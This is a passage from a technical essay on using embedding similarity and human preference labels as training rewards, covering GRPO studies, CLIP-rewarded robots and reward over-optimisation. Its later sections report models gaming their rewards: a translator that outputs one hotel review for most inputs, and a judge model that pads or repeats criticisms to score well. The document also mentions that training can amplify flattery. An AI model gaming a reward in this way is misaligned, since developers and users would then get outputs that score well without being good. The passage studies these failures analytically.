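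*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on simple measurements, where the right order is beyond dispute. For example, an encoder should place "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The encoders got such comparisons right 68% of the time on average, and the best one 75%. The two models examined most closely placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because both numbers end in ".5". Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter encoder scored 68.8%, and its 0.6-billion-parameter encoder scored 69.4%.

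Cosine similarity gives every entry of the embedding the same weight, so it might dilute useful information that the embedding contains. Opitz and Michail tested this by fitting a weight for each entry, and accuracy on new examples rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%. A more complex scorer might extract more, but cosine similarity doesn't account for all the errors.

### A false answer that beats a true one

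Suppose the reference answer is an instruction from a drug trial: "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness." One output replaces "withhold" with "administer", which could harm a patient, yet it shares at least nine of the reference's eleven words. Another output, "Anyone whose chest feels tight should not get the trial medicine," is correct but shares only two.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a cosine of 0.96 for the "administer" version, using an encoder in commercial use. The correct paraphrase is invented for this example, but Frias made 180 comparisons of the same kind, using 20 sentences and nine encoder set-ups. In every case, completely rewording the sentence moved its embedding further than reversing its meaning did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. If distance is one minus the cosine, the false answer is about 0.04 from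 the reference. At 2.6 times that distance, the correct paraphrase would have a cosine of about 0.90. If these were the only two answers in a group, GRPO would give the false one an advantage of +1 and the true one -1.

This happens because people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, while a paraphrase replaces most of the words. The grant-funding example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* fits this explanation because its negation added one word and its harmless change involved two.

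Embeddings do capture some meaning. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best encoders scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal between 79% and 90% of the time. Several others did nearly as well on one of the two tasks, but the one in commercial use performed close to chance. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports something similar for encoders that handle both images and text. Adding "not" shifts the text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the similarity score reflects this shift poorly.

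The commercial encoder did worse than it did on negation when a rewrite changed a quantity or weakened "must" to "should". Frias's collections have only ten pairs in each condition, and one person labelled them all, so the exact rates could change a good deal with other texts.

The score for a single pair can vary widely between encoders. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which deals with medical reports, gives cosines from three encoders. For "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", the cosines were 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. For "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer", which mean the same, they were 0.95, 0.97 and 0.92. The third encoder scored the contradictory pair higher than the equivalent pair.

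Social bias could enter in the same way. Encoders learn from text that people wrote, and if that text mostly describes nurses as women, a sentence about a male nurse may get a lower similarity score for a reason unrelated to its quality. The agreement rates of BLEU and BERTScore on Arena would not reveal this bias, because it would decide few of the comparisons.

Embedding scores can agree with human judgements on 74% of Arena pairs and still be high for a wrong drug instruction, because few of those pairs depend on a single word. Two different chatbots usually give answers that differ in many ways at once. During training, the score has to rank several answers by the same policy to the same prompt. These answers will often resemble one another more than the Arena pairs do, so the agreement rate may be lower. A developer would have to measure it on such groups.

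### What is wrong with the human labels?

People chose the longer answer in 65.1% of the Arena pairs. This may be partly reasonable, since longer answers can contain more useful information. But length is also easy to notice, and a reward model can come to rely on it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on human choices after swapping some of the labels at random. The correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which leaves no preference to learn.

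Human judgements can also reward flattery, since a rater who holds a mistaken opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it. Lambert warns that subtle biases like this pass directly from preference data into the model, and Wu cites work showing that training can amplify flattery when raters' choices favour it.

Raters also work quickly, and they may not remember much of what they read. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They didn't object in 91% of these 200 cases, and many then gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected.

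The result suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor check. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since the original choices may have been sensible. The page also showed only one response, so participants had to spot the swap from memory, and about 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps.

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped response described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate". A human rater who doesn't know the subject can easily mistake a confident tone for knowledge.

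Experts can help with this, but they also disagree. In *What Users Cannot See*, two experts rated how far replies soothed people, reframed their problems or endorsed their views. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. In Chang and colleagues' study, two co-authors compared outputs, and their kappa was 0.34 on the pairs where both had a clear preference.

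Many labels in existing datasets are disputed. Wu's participants agreed with the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's creators agreed with their annotators' choices 63% of the time.

### Noise and bias

Whether errors like these matter depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose nine people compare the same two answers, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least five are right is

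$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.75^k\,0.25^{9-k} \approx 0.95.$$

Running an embedding score repeatedly can't raise its accuracy above, say, 75% of pairs, because it gives the same answer each time. Its errors are systematic. A different encoder or more references might correct some of them, but only where the new errors differ from the old ones.

But raters often make the same mistakes as each other. Suppose the worse answer is longer and more confident in one pair out of five, and each rater is right only 35% of the time on those pairs. Each rater is right 85% of the time on the other pairs, so average accuracy is still 75%.

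| Votes per pair | Raters with independent errors | Raters misled by the same pairs | Same embedding score repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| 9 | 95% | 83% | 75% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% | 75% |

In the third column, extra votes help at first because they remove random mistakes on the easy pairs, but eventually they do harm because a large crowd gets nearly all the misleading pairs wrong.

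Developers usually buy one label for each of many pairs and rarely buy nine for the same pair. The reward model then averages out random errors across similar examples. In Wu's experiments, swapping a random 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Errors with a pattern had a larger effect. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, the model changed its preference on 40% of pairs if the swaps affected the closest comparisons, and on 23% if they affected the clearest ones. People are also most likely to be swayed by length, tone or page layout when the comparison is close.

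Statisticians express shared errors as a number of effective votes. If $k$ raters' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between pairs of raters, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people. The models came from seven families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

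*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar result for ten open models, whose combined votes carried as much information as 3.51 independent votes. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Replacing human raters with a panel of models therefore gives a developer more votes, but these add much less new information than the same number of independent votes would.

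Kohli also reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. So people's errors also overlap, though apparently less than the models' do. These annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another or which of two explanations fitted a story. Length and flattery can also mislead raters who compare chatbot answers, so their errors may overlap more.

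## How good are models trained on embedding scores?

An agreement rate measures how well a score ranks existing answers, not how good a model becomes after training on that score. In two studies from mid-2025, researchers trained the same models on several rewards, including BERTScore. Li and colleagues, who built PrefBERT, found that training on BERTScore made a small model much worse, but Chang and colleagues found that it worked about as well as training on a reward model. Chang also co-wrote the PrefBERT paper.

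### PrefBERT, BERTScore and a reward model

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on about 29,500 prompts. They trained each model once with each of four rewards: ROUGE-L (a string-overlap score), BERTScore, PrefBERT and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons. As a baseline, they also fine-tuned each model directly on the reference answers.

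The prompts and references came from three collections. ELI5 contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. An older OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca. LongForm pairs existing texts, such as Wikipedia articles, with instructions a language model wrote to fit them. GPT-4 rated on a scale of 1 to 5 the trained models' answers to 3,346 new prompts, and four of the authors rated answers from the 3B models.

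| Training | 1.5B model, GPT-4 rating | 3B model, GPT-4 rating | 3B model, human rating | 3B model, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| 3B reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

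Training on BERTScore cut the share of the 1.5B model's answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher from 39% to 6.5%. The 3B model hardly changed, and the human raters saw no real difference from the starting model. PrefBERT has only 150 million parameters, but it improved both models' GPT-4 ratings almost as much as the reward model did.

The human raters disagreed with GPT-4 most about the model trained with the reward model, which GPT-4 ranked first among the 3B models and people ranked second to last. Its answers averaged 710 words, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The raters found its answers wordy and incomplete, probably because many hit the 1,024-token limit. The length may be a fault of this reward model rather than of human comparisons in general. In the study by Chang and colleagues, training with a different reward model produced shorter answers than training with BLEU for both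 Qwen models, but longer ones for Llama.

PrefBERT's lead in the human ratings is less certain than it looks. The raters were the paper's authors, and although they didn't see the models' names, they may have recognised their method by its formatting. The PrefBERT model used headings, lists or similar formatting in 81% of its answers, compared with 29% for the starting model. The published averages also contain an error, because the PrefBERT model's overall average is given as 3.36 but its ratings for the three collections are 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5.

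The evaluation was supposed to cover 150 prompts, but some of the overall figures fit a smaller number. For example, 37.80% of the starting model's answers and 13.41% of the fine-tuned model's were rated 4 or higher, which match 31 and 11 out of 82. If each model received only 82 ratings, the PrefBERT model's improvement over the starting model, from 38% to 51% rated 4 or higher, has a margin of error of about 15 points and could be due to chance.

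One example also suggests that style influenced the paper's analysis. The prompt asked for three sentences about a named man. The starting model described a film actor, while the PrefBERT model described the founder of an online furniture shop. Li and colleagues prefer the second answer for its depth and context, but don't discuss which answer is true.

It isn't clear whether people or a language model produced the ratings used to train PrefBERT. Li and colleagues call them human, but one of the two sources, Prometheus-preference, contains 200,000 detailed ratings and comes from a project that trains language models to act as judges. At 50 cents each, that many human ratings would cost \$100,000, so a language model may well have produced this source's ratings. PrefBERT's results would then be partly evidence for the usefulness of AI labels.

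### BLEU and BERTScore on hard prompts

Chang and colleagues started from base models, which can predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They trained these models on the hardest 5,000 of 50,000 prompts, as ranked by the starting model's BLEU scores. People wrote about 45% of the references in the full pool, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

The next table shows average scores over four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The Llama model had already been fine-tuned once on the full pool, because the base version was too weak to start from.

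| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning on references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on references, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

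Random rewards barely changed the 7B model, so its improvement with BLEU came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning alone. Training with BLEU improved the 7B model 89% as much as training with the reward model did, and the 3B model 61% as much. On Llama, BLEU did better than the reward model by less than a point.

When fine-tuning on the same references ran for as many steps as the reinforcement learning, it did about as well as training with either reward on the 7B model, and better on the 3B model. A developer with good references might not need a reward. Chang and colleagues warn that the two methods differ too much for a completely fair comparison, and matching the number of steps means going through the same 5,000 examples many times.

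Most of these experiments used BLEU, which involves no embeddings. Only one run used BERTScore, training the 7B model on the 1,000 hardest prompts with five references for each. With those prompts, training on BERTScore or on BLEU with five references gave an average of 44.2, and training on the reward model gave 44.1. On this evidence, embeddings offered no advantage over counting shared words. Training on the average of BLEU and the reward model gave 43.9, although that combination had matched human judgments more often than either score alone.

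Human raters compared only the versions of the 7B model trained with BLEU and with the reward model. Two co-authors, who had not seen any outputs before, each judged 120 pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer. One rated the BLEU model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second rater preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so the BLEU model had more outright wins only if that rater called ties in fewer than 5% of pairs. With 120 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. The comparison rules out a very large difference between the two models, but it did not include BERTScore.

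*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) later compared its own models, trained with a strong reward model, with the released BLEU-trained ones and concluded that the reward model provides a better signal. But it compared finished models from different projects, and its own models also learned to reason before answering, so the reward is only one of several possible causes of the difference.

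### Why do the BERTScore results differ?

The quality of the references is one possible explanation. Training on similarity moves the policy towards the reference, which should help only if the reference is better than what the starting model would have written.

Fine-tuning gives a rough test of training on embedding scores, since it also moves the model towards the references. In the study by Li and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4's rating of the 1.5B model to 2.57 and of the 3B model to 2.59. The two models had started from different ratings, which suggests that imitating these references earns about 2.6. GPT-4 was given the reference when it rated each answer, which should have favoured imitation. In the study by Chang and colleagues, fine-tuning improved every model, and training on BERTScore improved the one model they tried it on.

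The hypothesis also predicts that training should do the most harm where the references are worst. The ELI5 references are casual Reddit answers, some of them probably wrong. The table gives the change in GPT-4's rating from the starting model:

| Model and training | ELI5 | LongForm | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, fine-tuning | -1.43 | -0.11 | -0.11 |
| 1.5B, BERTScore | -1.27 | -0.40 | -0.39 |
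| 3B, fine-tuning | -1.71 | -0.67 | -0.43 |
| 3B, BERTScore | -0.11 | -0.09 | -0.12 |
| 3B, PrefBERT | +0.19 | +0.66 | +0.41 |

The 1.5B model's results fit the prediction well, but the 3B model's don't, because training with BERTScore lowered its ratings by about the same small amount in all three collections, while fine-tuning on the same Reddit answers lowered them a lot. Training with PrefBERT raised the ratings in all three collections, using the same references. PrefBERT learned from ratings what good answers tend to look like, so it may reward clear structure even where the reference has none. Scoring answers against randomly swapped references would show how much PrefBERT depends on the reference.

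An experiment by Chang and colleagues also counts against the simple version of the hypothesis. They trained the 7B model with BLEU on the 1,000 hardest prompts, using references from one model at a time. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, raised its average benchmark score only from 34.3 to 34.6. References from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised it to 41.9, close to the 42.4 reached with Claude's references, even though that Llama model itself scores only 40.1 on these benchmarks.

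Length may explain the Gemini result. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512, so it could not closely match many of them. A useful reference therefore has to be better than the policy's usual answers but still close to something the policy can write.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model had to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity, so the original text was a perfect reference. Training on pairs chosen by BERTScore slightly lowered two measures of how much of the original's content survived. Training on pairs chosen by a language-model judge raised both measures substantially but lowered BERTScore. However, training on the BERTScore pairs hardly raised even BERTScore. That training used Direct Preference Optimization on a fixed set of pairs, and might have had more effect with outputs generated during training.

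Differences between the starting models probably matter more than the references alone. On the benchmarks that Chang and colleagues used, the base version of Qwen2.5-3B averages 30.1 before training and 33.8 after training with BLEU. The instruct version, which Li and colleagues started from, averages 39.6 without further training. A base model often fails to answer the question at all. For example, when given a prompt for headlines about bio-energy, the base 7B model replied with a programming exercise about fruit. Almost any sensible reference helps with that, and even a crude score can separate answers from non-answers. An instruct model has already learned to answer, so the score has to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones.

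The choice of prompts also had a large effect. With BLEU as the reward, the 7B model averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on 1,000 random ones, and 33.4 after the easiest, slightly below its starting score. Li and colleagues did not select prompts by difficulty, and they trained for longer. Their models produced about 118,000 answers during training, compared with about 8,000 in the BERTScore run on hard prompts, so their models had many more chances to find answers that score well without being good.

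Li and colleagues suggest that the rewards from BERTScore and ROUGE-L varied too little to give a useful signal. This seems inconsistent with the results for the 1.5B model, which changed a lot for the worse. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so a weak signal would more likely make training noisy than prevent the model from learning.

A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. A developer could train both the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B with BERTScore, once using Reddit answers as references and once using answers of a suitable length written by a strong model. If reference quality matters most, the Reddit answers should make both versions worse. The base version should improve with either set of references if the starting point matters most.

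### Cosine similarity with larger models

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, tested plain cosine similarity on larger models. They trained the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, Tulu and Infinity. They computed the reward with an encoder of either 33 million or 8 billion parameters, and compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on the same references.

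On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on Infinity with the small encoder had a win rate of 26.3%, compared with 21.0% after fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning followed by training with the cosine reward did best, at 30.7%. Imitating the references had therefore not taught the model everything it could learn from them, which fits the view that a fine-tuned model's answers are usually somewhat worse than the ones it imitates.

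Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard tests and counted how often the cosine reward beat fine-tuning. For the 32B model trained on Tulu, it won 13 of the 18 with the small encoder and 15 with the large one. The count leaves out how the starting model did. Here are four of the tests for that model:

| Test | Starting model | Fine-tuning | Cosine, small encoder | Cosine, large encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
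| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.6 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 48.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 57.8 | 48.6 | 57.8 | 58.7 |

The cosine reward improved the model's performance in mathematics. It beat fine-tuning on TruthfulQA mostly because fine-tuning made the model worse, and it clearly lost on code. Fine-tuning also did more damage than the cosine reward in the smaller models. Llama's MMLU score fell from 65.4 to 57.0 with fine-tuning on Tulu but only to 65.0 with the cosine reward. The Tibetan experiments also found less damage to existing skills, but they have the same weakness. Their learning rate for fine-tuning was 10 to 30 times as high as for reinforcement learning, so gentler updates could explain much of the difference.

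The comparison with fine-tuning also doesn't show whether a reward model would have done better than the cosine at this size. These results come from benchmarks and language-model judges. Among this section's text models trained on an embedding score, the largest whose answers people rated has 3 billion parameters.

The largest policy in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and it was a base model with plenty to learn from ordinary references. But a developer may not be able to find better references for a large model that already answers well. For the strongest models, no other model could write better references, so experts would have to write them, at a price that removes the main advantage of embedding scores.

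### Robots trained on similarity alone

A robot can learn from a written description of the goal, without a better robot to imitate. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses, describing each in one sentence and using CLIP similarity as the only reward. One author watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

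| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The humanoid has round feet, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible in this simulator. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't reliably tell them apart. The reward worked for poses with a distinctive outline and did worse when only the position of the arms mattered. For each pose, the researchers evaluated the version with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, so the table shows that training can succeed but doesn't show how often.

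The result depended heavily on the encoder. The largest public CLIP model taught the humanoid to kneel in 100% of attempts, while three smaller ones had a success rate of 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues also measured how closely each encoder's reward matched human labels of whether the humanoid was kneeling, using

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. A perfect match gives $D = 0$, and no correlation gives about 0.71. This distance shrank steadily as the encoders grew, with nothing to indicate where success would jump from 0% to 100%. A developer who checked only the agreement with human labels could not have predicted which encoder would work.

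The appearance of the scene also mattered. With the simulator's original colours and camera angle, the humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position then raised it to 100%. The hill-climbing car's training also succeeded only with realistic textures.

Sontakke and colleagues ran into the same limit with RoboCLIP. A written goal worked only in scenes that resembled the videos the encoder was trained on. For other scenes, they used a demonstration video as the goal, or trained the robot on the written goal first and then fine-tuned it on a single demonstration. In a simulated kitchen, a robot trained on a video of someone opening a sliding cabinet also copied the quick swiping motion, and one trained to open a hinged cabinet copied an unusual twist of the wrist. A robot trained on a video therefore learns how the person moved as well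 as the goal, whether or not the developer wants it to.

These experiments date from 2023, and encoders have improved since. The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues still lists two approaches: using a ready-made model unchanged and fine-tuning it on data from the robot's setting. ROVED, a later method, supplements the embeddings with a few human labels.

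## What happens when the score is optimised hard?

Training on a score makes high-scoring outputs more common, and those are the outputs whose scores are most likely to overstate their quality. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the score but lowers real quality.

### Why training selects for errors

Suppose a score is the true quality of an output plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If the score picks the better of two outputs 74% of the time, its correlation with quality is 0.68. If we sample 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, its score is on average 3.67 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Its quality is only 1.72 standard deviations above the mean, and the remaining 1.95 is error.

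Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For quality $X$ and error $Z$, the expected quality of an output with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

In the example the fraction is 0.47, so each extra point of score adds about half a point of quality, and quality never falls, however strongly one selects for a high score.

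Quality falls only if the score's errors are worse on unusual outputs. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It will keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps, but nobody would notice this on answers of normal length.

Errors can also be large but very rare. Suppose one output in a million is a nonsense sentence with a nearly perfect score. An audit of 889 ordinary pairs, the number in Chang and colleagues' Arena test, has about a 0.2% chance of including one. Someone who samples a million outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of finding one of these sentences. Reinforcement learning may need far fewer samples, because each update makes outputs like the last high scorers more likely in the next batch.

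### A hotel review for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, showed how far this can go. They first trained small translation models in the ordinary way, on up to 4.3 million sentence pairs, and then continued training on one automatic score at a time. For each source sentence $x$, the model proposed 12 translations $\hat{y}$, and training reduced the expected loss

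$$\sum_{\hat{y}} P(\hat{y} \mid x)\,\Delta(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $y$ is the reference translation and $\Delta$ is larger when the score is lower. Like reinforcement learning, this moves probability towards the candidates that score well.

One of the scores was BLEURT, which, like PrefBERT, predicts the rating a person would give. COMET and UniTE also learned from human ratings. BERTScore and BLEU only match an output against the reference, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. The table shows what happened in translation from English to German by the time each score had reached its peak:

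| Score used for training | Steps to its peak | Change in that score | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 100 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | 550 | +13.4% | -14.8% | -3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, with source sentence | 600 | +21.7% | -39.1% | -15.3% | -4.3% |
| BLEURT | 5,750 | +15.0% | -100% | -107% | -435% |
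| BARTScore | 1,950 | +92.2% | -100% | -177% | -574% |

(A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.)

The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating and wrote the same German hotel review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. The review says roughly that the location was excellent and the staff were obliging and "helphelpful". For another 386 sentences, the model wrote a version that differed by one capital letter. The review has a BLEURT score of 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

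Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the translations as entropy. The human translations had 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, while those from the model trained on BLEURT had 6.58 bits, equivalent to 96 equally common sentences. The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

For BLEURT, they point to the training data. The English–German collection contains many hotel reviews that say almost the same thing, so a translation model can easily produce one whatever the source sentence is. BLEURT's own training examples came partly from the same kind of data, which may be why it gives such sentences high scores. For BARTScore, they blame the method, because a score based on probability gives higher scores to text that is easy to predict, such as a repeated word.

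BLEURT also collapsed on translation from English to Chinese, but in all three directions into English, COMET and UniTE rose and the other scores stayed steady. A developer who had tested BLEURT only on translations into English would have thought it safe.

### Why did BERTScore hold up?

BERTScore is not trained on human ratings, yet it passed the test that BLEURT failed. This is limited evidence in BERTScore's favour, because the model hardly changed during training. The score peaked after 100 steps with an improvement of 0.7%. BERTScore may have no weakness of this kind, or 12 similar candidates per sentence may have been too few to reveal one.

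BERTScore's design makes it difficult for one output to score well against every reference. Each word needs a similar word in the other text, and a sentence about hotel staff can't closely match both "123" and a wish for sunshine. BLEURT doesn't have this constraint, because it is a trained function that can return any number for any pair of texts.

Cosine similarity between whole texts also has a limit here. The best stock reply is the one closest to the average reference. If the reference embeddings have length 1 and an average cosine of $c$ with one another, that reply's average cosine is at most

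$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[e_{\text{ref}}]\big\| = \sqrt{c}.$$

If $c = 0.25$, no single answer can average more than 0.5. If the encoder places all texts close together, so that $c = 0.64$, the limit rises to 0.8. Varied references and an encoder that spreads them out therefore give some protection against stock replies, but not against errors that depend on the prompt, such as a missing "not".

### Two remedies, and a later failure

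Yan and colleagues repaired the BLEURT training in two ways. One was to keep some of the ordinary training, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference translation token by token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reference}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed steady while the scores trained on human ratings rose. The other remedy was to train on two scores together. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore worked, and combining BLEURT with COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% without lowering the matching scores. In both cases the translations were again as varied as the human ones.

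However, they judged these repairs by the automatic scores, with no human ratings. They acknowledge that this method can't find a weakness that all the scores share.

BLEURT and these small translation models are now dated, but similarity rewards still fail in much the same way. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy was a judge, a model that writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. Part of its reward was the similarity between its critique and a human one. A language model measured this similarity instead of an encoder, but the calculation used precision, recall and F1, as BERTScore does.

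Before training, several versions of the reward were checked on 49 labelled critiques. The most accurate one used recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. It was right on 46 of the 49, compared with 42 for the F1 version with the same judge. In training, the recall reward failed because the model learned to keep adding criticisms until some matched the human critic's. Its reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

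Wang and colleagues switched to F1 because it lowers the reward for irrelevant points, but in long runs the model learned to repeat one good criticism many times. Its outputs became extremely long, and it chose the better answer less often. They then instructed the language model that measured similarity to check for repetition first. A developer who had chosen the reward by its accuracy on ordinary critiques would have chosen the one that failed first.

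### How far can one push a score?

Plotting the whole curve requires knowing the real quality at every stage, which would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them, optimised answers against a small model, and graded the results with the large one.

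They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy as it is, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This is equivalent to a new policy whose KL divergence from the old one is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the real gain in quality followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

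Here $\alpha$ determines how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the errors catch up. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Both depend on the reward model and on the method. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ gives these results:

| Answers sampled, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
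| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which takes about 147 samples. Ten samples give 83% of the maximum, and going from 147 to 1,000 loses only 5% of it. So a developer loses little by stopping early or overshooting moderately. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

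For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With the same two numbers, it would be at about $d = 20$, or a KL divergence of 400. This doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have different values for the two methods. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement and also for the same damage. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore little help in choosing one for the other.

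Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are not much of a test of how policy size affects the peak.

Fresh labels should move the peak further out. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate an extra gain of

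$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, four rounds add about 3.5 to a gain of 4.2. The paper derives the formula for this from the fitted curve but does not test it. The formula can't hold as $k$ grows without limit, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round.

### What do more comparisons buy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

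$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

They treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average, which grows very slowly. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, a policy that learns only from them can't do better than pick the best of those. Separately, no policy within a KL budget of $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

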